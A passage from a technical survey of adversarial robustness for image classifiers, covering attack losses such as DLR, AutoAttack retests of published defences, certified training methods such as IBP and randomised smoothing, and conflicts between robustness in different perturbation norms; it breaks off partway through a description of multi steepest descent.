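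The loss function can cause a much larger failure. The cross-entropy gradient shrinks towards zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. If there are two classes and the correct one scores 1 higher than the other, its probability is 0.73. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged, but it pushes this probability so close to 1 that a computer using standard precision rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient is then zero, so PGD cannot change the input.

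Targeted APGD avoids this by using a version of the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For scores z₁ ≥ z₂ ≥ z₃ ≥ … in order of size and correct-class score z_y, the basic form is

DLR = −(z_y − highest score of any other class) / (z₁ − z₃)

If the correct class scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the DLR is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying the scores by 100 gives −200/400, which is still −0.5. The DLR is positive only when the model is wrong, so a perturbation that pushes it above zero always causes an error. Robey and colleagues showed that raising the cross-entropy loss does not guarantee an error.

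Croce and Hein measured both effects on 43 networks trained for L∞ robustness. The table shows average robust accuracy, with PGD run at its most successful fixed step size.

| Loss the attack maximises | PGD, fixed step | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Carlini and Wagner's margin loss | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Adapting the step size lowered average accuracy by one or two points, while switching from cross-entropy to either of the other losses lowered it by more than four. The choice of loss made a far greater difference for individual networks. One CIFAR-10 network had 81.30% accuracy on unaltered images and 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy, but only 41.16% under targeted APGD.

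### How far published results fell

Croce and Hein retested 49 published networks, not counting randomised defences. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The table includes three defences from 2020, by Zhang and Xu, Pang et al., and Xiao et al. The perturbation limit is at or close to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST.

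| Network | Published | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Wong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 46.06% | 45.90% | 43.22% | 43.74% | 53.32% | 43.21% |
| Zhang and Xu, CIFAR-10 | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
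| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 89.62% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

Square Attack left the accuracy of Zhang and Xu's network within two points of the published figure, so the network would have passed a check with that attack alone. A gradient attack with a better loss cut its accuracy almost in half. On Xiao and colleagues' network, however, Square Attack did better than every gradient attack, and FAB found no adversarial examples. No single attack in the set would have been a reliable test for all of these networks.

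The retest also weakens the claim that PGD is a universal first-order attack, because targeted APGD and FAB use only gradients and still found many adversarial examples that PGD had missed. The robust accuracy of the standard PGD-trained network on CIFAR-10 fell by only three percentage points in total, but for defences whose training or design distorted the loss, the results of two gradient attacks could differ by more than 30 points.

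Randomised defences did no better. When Croce and Hein attacked them, averaging each gradient over 20 random draws, accuracy fell by more than ten points in seven of nine tests.

### What gradient-free attacks find on PGD-trained networks

On networks properly trained with PGD, gradient-free attacks usually add little. To check whether PGD training subtly masks gradients, Uesato and colleagues ran SPSA, a gradient-free attack, on a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network. Accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only about two of the 1,000 images they tested (0.2%).

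AutoAttack gives a similar result for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. Targeted APGD left 44.28% accuracy and all four attacks together left 44.04%, so the other three fooled the network on only another 0.24% of images. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Square Attack alone left 53.10% accuracy. It missed many known adversarial examples, so it could also have missed unknown ones.

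MNIST is the main exception. Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks on all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested, and it beat the gradient attacks by two percentage points on the network from Mądry and colleagues. That network's first layer thresholds pixels, so small changes to dark pixels have no gradient, which may explain the difference. White-box attacks can still catch up with enough effort. Andriushchenko and colleagues gave Square Attack 50 restarts of up to 20,000 queries each and lowered the network's accuracy to 88.25%, while the best white-box result at the time was 88.13%. Square Attack did much better on the same network under the L2 norm, which had not been used in training.

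One MNIST network trained on provable bounds had a certified accuracy of 93.32%, which is a proven lower limit on its accuracy under any attack within the allowed perturbation size. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so it can have missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of images. The strongest single attack other than Square Attack reduced it only to 94.88%.

### Robustness tests in 2026

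Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested whether a larger set of attacks could improve on AutoAttack. Their attacks search for the smallest perturbation that fools the model, so one run shows how accuracy falls as the radius grows. They used 17 defended networks to choose a combination of attacks, then tested it on 13 others with a budget of 12,000 forward and backward passes per image. The table compares this combination with AutoAttack at AutoAttack's usual radii.

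| Norm | Networks on which the new set matched or beat AutoAttack | Average change in measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |
| L2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |

In the L∞ norm, AutoAttack is therefore about as strong as the best available combination of gradient attacks. In the L2 norm, the combination's gains over AutoAttack came from networks trained in the L∞ norm. One such ImageNet network had an accuracy of 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combination. On the four CIFAR-10 networks trained in the L2 norm, the two accuracies differed by at most 0.1 points.

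Scionis and colleagues used only gradient attacks and acknowledge that their test is unreliable for defences that obfuscate gradients. When they varied the L2 radius on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel summarises all 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench's four main categories. The last column shows how much less accurate the robust models are on unaltered images, on average, than ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture.

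| Category | Models | Average accuracy, unaltered images | Average accuracy, AutoAttack | Average loss on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points |

The best CIFAR-10 model in the L∞ category is MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, a large convolutional network that scores 75.28%. The highest score in Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison was 59.53%, so robustness has improved considerably on the same test.

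Researchers have also looked for signs of robustness in the path that PGD takes. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained two small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, using PGD at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. At a test radius of 0.1, their accuracies were similar, at 72.98% and 75.26%, and their average losses rose in much the same way during a 20-step attack, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. At a radius of 0.2, their accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that the loss curve does not reliably reveal robustness. The experiment shows that a loss curve at one radius is a poor guide to robustness at another, but not that the curve is misleading at its own radius.

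Durgule's measurements of gradient direction are more informative. At the first step, the cosine between successive gradients averaged 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the more robust network trained at 0.2. Unstable gradients therefore do not prove a collapse like the one seen in FGSM training. He did not run a gradient-free attack, so some masking in the second network remains possible.

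### Why training still uses gradients

A gradient-free search could in principle replace PGD in the inner maximisation, and the network could then no longer lower its training loss just by distorting its gradients. But this would take far more computation. Training with seven-step PGD takes 16 forward and backward passes per image, including the weight update. Training with a search of 5,000 queries, as in AutoAttack's version of Square Attack, would take 5,002. That is about 300 times as many passes, or about 200 times the computation if a backward pass takes twice as much as a forward one. At those ratios, the PGD training run that took Wong and colleagues 69 minutes would take 10 to 15 days.

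Stopping each search at the first error would save some of this time, but less as training succeeded, because a search uses its whole budget on any image that the network classifies robustly.

Gradient-free searches need many queries because each query returns little information. A backward pass gives the slope for all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image at once, while a pair of SPSA queries gives the slope along a single direction. The difference grows with image size. An undefended ImageNet network kept 29% accuracy after up to 300 SPSA steps with 256 directions each, and its accuracy reached zero only with 8,192 directions per step. Uesato and colleagues conclude that current adversarial training would not be viable for non-differentiable models. They argue that developers should build "transparent" models, for which some efficient attack comes close to finding the true worst case.

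Another approach is to train a second network to produce or control the attack. In *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack*, first released in 2018, Jiang, Chen and colleagues trained an attacker network that outputs a perturbation and can take the classifier's gradient as an input. LAS-AT, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead trains a network to choose PGD's radius, step size and number of steps for each image. These settings can adapt as the classifier changes, but PGD still computes the perturbation from the classifier's gradient. Such learned attackers can make the search faster or more varied, but they remain vulnerable to gradient masking.

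## Training on provable bounds instead of attacks

Adversarial training with PGD, gradient-free searches or learned attackers uses high-loss inputs that the attack finds. The loss at such an input is only a lower bound on the highest loss in the perturbation set.

Certified training replaces the search with a calculation that covers the whole set and gives an upper bound:

loss at the point found ≤ worst loss in the set ≤ computed bound

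Training then lowers this bound. Distorting the gradients doesn't help lower it, because the bound has to hold at every point in the set, including points that following the gradients wouldn't reach. A misclassified input has a cross-entropy loss of at least ln 2, so if the bound for an image is below ln 2, the network is provably robust on that image.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest such calculation is interval bound propagation (IBP). It works through the network layer by layer and gives each neuron a range that contains every value it can take within the perturbation set. In an L∞ ball, each input value starts with a range of radius ε around its original value. If the inputs to a linear layer have centres μ and radii r, the outputs have

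centre = Wμ + b,  radius = |W|r

where W holds the weights, b the biases, and |W| the absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU, IBP applies the function to both ends of the range.

The ranges are always valid but can be too wide. Take the function |x₁ − x₂|, which a network can build from two ReLUs as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and let both inputs vary between −0.1 and 0.1:

1. The differences x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ each have centre 0 and radius 0.1 + 0.1, so each lies between −0.2 and 0.2.
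2. Each ReLU output lies between 0 and 0.2.
3. The sum lies between 0 and 0.4.

The true maximum is 0.2, at x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = −0.1. IBP gives twice that because it treats the two ReLUs as independent, although they can never both be positive.

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) turns the ranges into a training loss by assuming the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class, then computing the cross-entropy as usual. It tightens this bound on the loss by bounding the difference between two scores directly. Suppose the correct class scores 3h and a rival scores 2h, where the neuron h lies between 1 and 2. Separate ranges allow a score of 3 for the correct class and 4 for the rival, which gives a loss of 1.31. But the correct class always leads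 by h, which is at least 1, so the loss is at most 0.31.

IBP takes about as much computation as two forward passes. Training has to begin with an easier objective, however, so Gowal and colleagues started with ε = 0 and mostly the ordinary loss, then gradually raised ε and the weight of the IBP loss.

### Linear relaxations

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, trained on a tighter bound. Like the verifiers described earlier, their method encloses each unstable ReLU between straight lines. If the ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the upper line is

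ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

For |x₁ − x₂|, let z = x₁ − x₂, so l = −0.2 and u = 0.2. The two ReLUs are at most 0.5z + 0.1 and −0.5z + 0.1. The z terms cancel in the sum, leaving an exact bound of 0.2. IBP cannot cancel them because it tracks only the ends of each range, not how each value depends on the inputs.

Finding the best bound of this kind requires solving a linear program for every image and every rival class, which is too slow for training. Wong and Kolter instead used the dual problem, a second linear program for which any feasible solution gives a valid bound. They showed that one backward pass through a slightly modified network produces such a solution. Their MNIST network had a proven error below 5.8% at ε = 0.1.

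The same calculation can screen inputs after deployment, when nobody knows the correct label. If the prediction provably stays the same throughout the ball around an incoming image, that image cannot be an altered copy of one that the network classifies differently. Wong and Kolter note that this test catches every adversarial example within the radius but flags some harmless inputs.

### Why looser bounds can train better networks

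Gowal and colleagues found that interval bound propagation (IBP) trained better networks than tighter bounds did. It raised the best certified accuracy from 80.68% to 91.95% on MNIST at ε = 0.3, and from 21.78% to 32.04% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They used IBP only for training and checked the finished networks with an exact solver, so the certificates could be tight even though the training bound was loose.

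Part of the explanation is that training can change the weights to tighten the IBP bound, so a bound that is poor for an arbitrary network can be nearly exact for one trained on it. Tighter relaxations also seem to be harder to optimise. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) cites earlier work that found the losses from these relaxations to be discontinuous and very sensitive to small changes in the weights.

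However, IBP training discourages useful functions whose parts cancel, such as |x₁ − x₂|, because IBP overestimates their range. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) found that most linear and convolutional layers widened the ranges by a factor of 10 to 100. Keeping the final ranges narrow therefore heavily constrains the weights, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

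### Randomised smoothing

IBP and linear relaxations have to follow the perturbation set through every layer, which becomes harder as networks grow. Randomised smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. For a given image, g returns the class that f is most likely to predict when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value.

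Let p_A be the probability of that class under the noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The prediction of g then stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.64.

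The formula holds because moving the image a distance d shifts the cloud of noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, this lowers the first term by d/σ and raises the second by the same amount, so the two are equal when d = R. Cohen and colleagues proved that the guarantee is tight, so certifying a larger radius would require knowing more about f than these two probabilities.

For a neural network, nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the guarantee is probabilistic. The certification program classifies many noisy copies of the image and calculates a lower limit for p_A at a chosen confidence level. If all of 1,000 copies get the same class, the lower limit is 0.993 at 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 2.5σ, assuming p_B takes up all the remaining probability. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises only to about 3.8σ. More noise gives a larger radius for the same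 p_A but makes the image harder to recognise.

A certificate of this kind shows only that the prediction is constant, so a certified prediction can still be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the same procedure as an attack, to find balls in which a smoothed classifier provably keeps giving the wrong answer.

Smoothing made certification possible on full-size ImageNet photographs, where Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at an L2 radius of 0.5. Because each image has 150,528 values, the largest L∞ ball that fits inside that L2 ball has a radius of only 0.33/255. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work that uses other noise distributions to certify regions of other shapes. It also reports that combining smoothing with adversarial training gave the best certified L2 radii at the time.

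### Combining a gradient attack with a bound

For L∞ balls, the best recent methods for ordinary ReLU networks combine PGD or FGSM with IBP. An attack underestimates the worst loss and IBP overestimates it, so a combination can come closer to the true value than either alone.

SABR, a method from Müller and colleagues, applies IBP to a small box around a point that PGD has found. If ε is 8 colour steps and the box radius is a quarter of that, the box extends 2 steps in each direction. For a colour value of 100 that PGD has raised to 108, SABR moves the centre back to 106, so the box covers 104 to 108 and stays inside the allowed range. SABR becomes PGD training if the box shrinks to a point, and IBP training if it grows to the full allowed range.

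Shrinking the box reduces the overestimate more than proportionally. For example, if a ReLU's input range is centred on −1, a radius of 2 produces outputs from 0 to 1, but a radius of 1 produces only 0. Müller and colleagues proved that the output range grows faster than linearly with the input radius, on average, when negative inputs are more common than positive ones, which they found to be the case in trained networks.

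De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, proposed a simpler mixture called MTL-IBP:

(1 − α) · loss at the attacked image + α · IBP loss

They found that it performed as well as more elaborate methods, and argued that the important property is being able to tune the loss anywhere between the two extremes. Closer approximations of the true worst loss did not always produce better networks.

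AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues published in June 2026, keeps the IBP term but changes the attack term. It first trains a "teacher" network adversarially. A second network, the "student", then learns to give the attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered one:

(1 − α) · KL(teacher on x, student on x + δ) + α · IBP loss

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the teacher gives the correct class 0.9 and a single rival 0.1, the ideal gap between the student's logits for the two classes is ln 9, about 2.2. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling however large the gap gets. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes training smoother.

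The teacher's robustness seems to matter less than expected. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, replacing the robust teacher with an ordinarily trained one lowered certified accuracy only from 35.85% to 35.37%. A similar method without a teacher reached 34.80%.

None of these mixtures is an upper bound on the worst loss, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the network is robust. The guarantee comes from running a verifier on the finished network. The IBP term makes that feasible by reducing the number of unstable neurons. It also seems to make a simple attack sufficient. De Palma and colleagues mostly used FGSM with a random start. Mao and colleagues found that certified training leaves fewer unstable neurons around each image than adversarial training, which makes the loss smoother and easier to search.

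### Accuracy and certified accuracy at the same radius

Mao and colleagues retrained the main methods on the same seven-layer network, and Melis and colleagues used the same design for AD-CERT. The networks trained with PGD and AD-CERT were tested with AutoAttack. Those trained with the other three methods were tested with a PGD attack combined with a verifier's search for adversarial examples, which Mao and colleagues consider slightly stronger than AutoAttack on such networks.

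| Data and ε | Training | Unaltered images | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | 0 of 10 images |
| | IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| | SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 78.71% | 35.93% | 0 of 10 images |
| | IBP | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
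| | SABR | 52.71% | 36.11% | 35.34% |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |
| | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | PGD | 46.78% | 33.16% | 0 of 10 images |
| | IBP | 26.77% | 19.84% | 19.82% |
| | SABR | 30.58% | 21.16% | 20.96% |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 28.49% | 27.73% |
| | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

For the certified networks, the last two columns closely bound the true robust accuracy. At 8/255, AD-CERT's robust accuracy is between 35.84% and 36.69%, and no attack within the ball can reduce it below 35.84%. The PGD-trained networks have no useful lower bound because the verifier timed out on all ten images.

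The PGD result at 8/255, which three of the certified methods beat even under attack, is unusually poor. Melis and colleagues trained the same network with PGD for 30 epochs instead of 240, on a different learning-rate schedule, and it was 76.14% accurate on unaltered images and 42.55% accurate under AutoAttack. Compared with that network, AD-CERT is 22 points less accurate on unaltered images and 6 points less accurate under attack, but it provides a guarantee. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, AD-CERT is almost as accurate as PGD on unaltered digits (98.85% against 99.43%), and its certified accuracy is 93.98%.

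The table's ranking of the certified methods may partly reflect how well each was tuned. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned the older methods more thoroughly. On Tiny-ImageNet, MTL-IBP then reached 30.67% certified accuracy, above AD-CERT, with 39.75% accuracy on unaltered images. They chose settings on the test images, as is common. When they used separate images for this instead, the results on CIFAR-10 were worse, so published figures probably overstate how many new images a verifier could certify, although the proofs for the individual test images remain valid.

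Progress has nearly stopped at larger radii. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy for ReLU networks rose from Gowal and colleagues' 32.04% in 2018 to 35.84% in 2026, and Kaulen and colleagues found that well-tuned IBP is still competitive there. The methods also tend to fail on the same images. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, six methods each failed to certify about 620 of the 10,000 test images, and all six failed on the same 452.

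SortNet, a different architecture, does better at 8/255. It limits how fast its outputs can change, so that shifting every input value by at most ε moves each score by at most ε. If the top score leads all others by more than 2ε, the prediction is provably robust to shifts of that size. Melis and colleagues list SortNet's certified accuracy as 40.39%, with 54.84% on unaltered images. At smaller radii, it does worse than the hybrid methods.

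### The case for staying with PGD

Researchers who prefer PGD training can point to much higher accuracy on large models. The best CIFAR-10 model in RobustBench classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, and 75.28% under AutoAttack. Its true robust accuracy would fall below SortNet's certified 40.39% only if AutoAttack had missed adversarial examples for another 35% of images. The difference is even larger on ImageNet. De Palma and colleagues cite an adversarially trained model with 57.70% accuracy under attack at 4/255. The best certified accuracy at the time was 9.54%, for a smaller perturbation of 1/255 and on shrunken images.

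The strength of this argument depends on how much the attacks miss. The gaps measured so far on standard PGD-trained networks are much smaller than 35 points. However, some defences with distorted gradients lost that much, and no verifier can yet rule out such a loss for a large model. Higher measured accuracy is therefore a good reason to choose PGD where occasional failures are tolerable, but a weaker reason where a single successful attack would do serious harm.

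Certification is also slow. Melis and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network for 2/255 took about seven hours to train and three days to certify. Kaulen contributed 60 problems based on MTL-IBP networks to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), arguing that better certified training has limited practical value if verifiers cannot establish the guarantees with a reasonable amount of computation. He and his colleagues would prefer networks that take little computation to verify. In their CIFAR-10 tests, cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the comparison between methods unchanged and reduced the verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 to 208 hours.

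Even a complete proof applies only to the perturbation set used in the calculation, so a certificate for an L∞ radius of 2/255 does not cover a change of 3/255 or a rotation.

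## Why robustness in one norm does not cover another

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, each between 0 and 1. The L∞ ball of radius 8/255 around it contains perturbations with an L2 length of up to 1.74. But a change of 0.5 to a single value, which has an L2 length of only 0.5, is about 16 times the limit for any one value, so PGD in this ball cannot reach it.

The table shows what an attacker can do at the radii that most CIFAR-10 studies use.

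| Ball | Largest change to a single value | Change to each value if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, radius 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| L2, radius 0.5 | 127.5/255 | 2.3/255 |
| L1, radius 12 | 255/255, for up to 12 values | 1/255 |

None of these balls contains another, so training in one leaves parts of the others unsearched. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lₚ-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, measured the effect by training the same network in each norm and attacking it in all three. Union accuracy is the share of images a network classifies correctly under all three attacks.

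| Training norm | Unaltered images | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| L2 | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| L1 | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |

L∞ training gave useful robustness in L2 but almost none in L1. Larger networks had the same weakness. Croce and Hein found that five published L∞-trained networks had union accuracies 46 to 58 points below their L∞ accuracies. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a smaller average drop of 23.5 points across ten RobustBench models, so the size of the gap depends on the models, radii and attacks. It also found that L∞-trained models were consistently weakest against L1 attacks.

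### A distribution in which two norms conflict

The obvious remedy is to train on several norms at once. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that this cannot always work. They used an artificial classification task in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability and each input has two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise.
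- Many weak features, x₁ to x_d, each follow a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, α is 3 and p₀ is 0.95. Then η is 0.03, so a single weak feature barely predicts the label. The sum of the weak features has a mean of 300 for the positive class and −300 for the negative class, with a standard deviation of 100. A classifier that uses the sign of this sum is right 99.9% of the time, while one that uses the sign of x₀ is right 95% of the time.

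The two classifiers have opposite weaknesses. An L∞ attacker with a radius of 0.06 can lower every weak feature by 0.06, which moves the mean sum from 300 to −300, but can hardly change x₀. An L1 attacker with a radius of 2 can flip x₀ from +1 to −1, but the same radius lets it lower the mean sum only from 300 to 298.

Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for the data distribution they studied, no classifier can be robust to both L∞ and L1 perturbations. With an L∞ radius of 2η and an L1 radius of 2, the average error across the two attacks is at least one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer. They call two perturbation types that conflict in this way "mutually exclusive perturbations".

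The two attacks can make opposite classes look identical. Suppose the L∞ attacker shifts the weak features of a positive input down by 2η. These features now follow the distribution of the negative class, while x₀ still equals +1 with probability p₀. If the L1 attacker flips x₀ in a negative input, the result has the same distribution. A classifier cannot tell these two inputs apart, so whenever it is right about one it is wrong about the other. The same is true with the classes swapped.

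A similar conflict exists between L∞ noise and small rotations and shifts. Suppose the features form a grid and the attacker can move x₀ to any of N positions. A shift of up to three pixels in each direction gives N = 49. A classifier can resist this attack by ignoring all N positions and using the remaining weak features, but it is then vulnerable to L∞ noise. If it relies on x₀, the attacker can move x₀ to hide it among the weak features. Tramèr and Boneh proved that the average error over the two attacks is at least one half minus a term of order 1/√N.

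These proofs show that a conflict between norms can come from the data, and that a better search or a larger network cannot remove such a conflict. Whether photographs contain one remains unproven. Tramèr and Boneh stress that their distribution is much simpler than real data, and suggest only that current networks may rely on superficial patterns with similar properties. People can usually recognise an image after either kind of attack, so features that survive both must exist. Experiments are needed to measure how much the norms conflict for trained networks.

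### Training on several perturbation types

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two training methods that run a separate attack on each training image for every perturbation type. "Max" training updates the weights using only the perturbation with the highest loss, which targets the worst case over the union of the perturbation sets. "Avg" training minimises the average loss over all the perturbations the attacks produce. With three norms, either method takes about three times as much computation as ordinary adversarial training.

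Adversarial training against L1 perturbations required a faster attack than standard PGD. Each PGD step moves in the direction that raises the loss fastest for a given step length. In the L1 norm, this means putting the whole step into the input value with the largest gradient in absolute value. For the gradient (2, −1, 0.5) and a step of 0.1, PGD adds 0.1 to the first value and leaves the other two unchanged. Starting from the original image, ten steps can therefore alter at most ten of its 3,072 values.

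Their attack, SLIDE (sparse L1 descent), divides each step equally among the values with the largest gradients. Keeping the top two values in the example gives the step (0.05, −0.05, 0). Keeping the top 1% on a CIFAR-10 image changes about 31 values per step. SLIDE also skips any value already at 0 or 1 that the gradient would push out of range. It was about as strong as EAD, a much slower L1 attack.

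The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for an L∞ radius of 4/255 combined with either an L1 radius of 2000/255 (about 7.8) or rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels.

| Second attack | Training | L∞ | Second attack alone | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | L∞ only | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 | L1 only | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| L1 | Avg | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| L1 | Max | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |
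| Rotation and shift | L∞ only | 71.0% | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| Rotation and shift | Rotation and shift only | 0.0% | 82.5% | 0.0% |
| Rotation and shift | Avg | 67.8% | 78.2% | 65.2% |
| Rotation and shift | Max | 69.6% | 75.2% | 65.7% |

Training on both attacks clearly helped, and accuracy was far above the chance level expected from the artificial task. Without a trade-off, though, a single network could match the specialists, with a union accuracy of 66.2% for the L1 pair and 71.0% for the rotation pair. Max training fell about five points short of both figures. Across the experiments, covering several perturbation types usually added 5 to 10 points of error.

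Both jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so they were large enough to fit the training set, and the drop in performance from joint training appeared on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorised more because they could not learn features that resisted both attacks.

### How training on several norms hid adversarial examples

On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh trained networks against L∞, L2 and L1 attacks with radii of 0.3, 2 and 10. Networks trained against a single norm reached 91.1%, 71.8% and 78.5% accuracy in their own norms. They also trained networks against all three and measured union accuracy, the share of inputs classified correctly under every attack. In tests that included gradient-free attacks, this was only 52.4% for max training, which uses the strongest attack on each input, and 49.9% for avg training, which uses all three.

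Part of the problem was that L∞ training on MNIST produces pixel thresholds, which mask gradients. L∞ attacks cannot raise a black pixel above the threshold, but L2 and L1 attacks can, because they may change a few pixels by a large amount. However, the gradient with respect to a black pixel is zero until the pixel crosses the threshold, so PGD has no signal to move it there.

The jointly trained networks used the same thresholds, which lowered their training loss in all three norms but gave real protection only in L∞. The L∞-trained network had a lower loss against gradient-based L2 and L1 attacks than the networks trained on those attacks. Minimising the training loss perfectly would therefore have led to thresholds that give no real protection in L2 or L1.

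Training with a strong multi-step attack does not always prevent gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks or extending certified training to several norms, but acknowledge that both would require a lot of computation.

### Attacks that blend two perturbation types

A network with high union accuracy can still fail if the attacker combines two kinds of change. Tramèr and Boneh tested this with "affine attacks". The attacker chooses a fraction β, makes a change of the first type with β times its usual budget, and adds a change of the second type with 1 − β times its usual budget. For example, if β is 0.5, the attacker could rotate an image by up to 15 degrees instead of 30 and then add L∞ noise of half the usual size.

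For a linear classifier, blending attacks from two norms gives the attacker no advantage. For example, if the score is 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃, an L∞ attacker with radius 0.1 can lower it by 0.35, and an L1 attacker with radius 0.15 can lower it by 0.30 by changing only x₁. Combining half of each attack lowers it by 0.325, which is less than the L∞ attack alone. Tramèr and Boneh proved this for any linear classifier and for any network that is linear within the two balls. Their artificial task shows that blending can help against non-linear classifiers, because at some radii a classifier can resist L∞ and L1 attacks separately, but no classifier can resist blends of the two.

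In the artificial task, combining noise with rotations is a stronger attack than using either alone, even against linear classifiers. Halving the rotation budget cuts the number of positions from 49 to 24 but reduces the damage by much less than half, because the best of 24 positions for hiding x₀ is nearly as harmful as the best of 49. The attacker can then use the other half of the budget for noise.

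The experiments on max-trained networks gave similar results.

| Data and perturbation types | Accuracy when the attacker picks one type | Accuracy when the attacker may blend them |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ and rotation | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ and rotation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ and L1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Attacks that blended two norms lowered accuracy by three points, which Tramèr and Boneh consider consistent with a nearly linear network. Blending noise with rotations lowered accuracy by 10 to 21 points, so testing each perturbation type separately can greatly overstate robustness to an attacker who combines them.

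### Multi steepest descent

Maini, Wong and Kolter, in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, argued that max and avg training perform poorly because each attack searches only its own ball. Their alternative, multi steepest descent (MSD), runs one search over all three:

1. Compute the gradient at the current perturbation.
2. Take a separate trial step for L∞, L2 and L1, and project each result into its own ball.
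3. Keep the result with the highest loss and continue from there.

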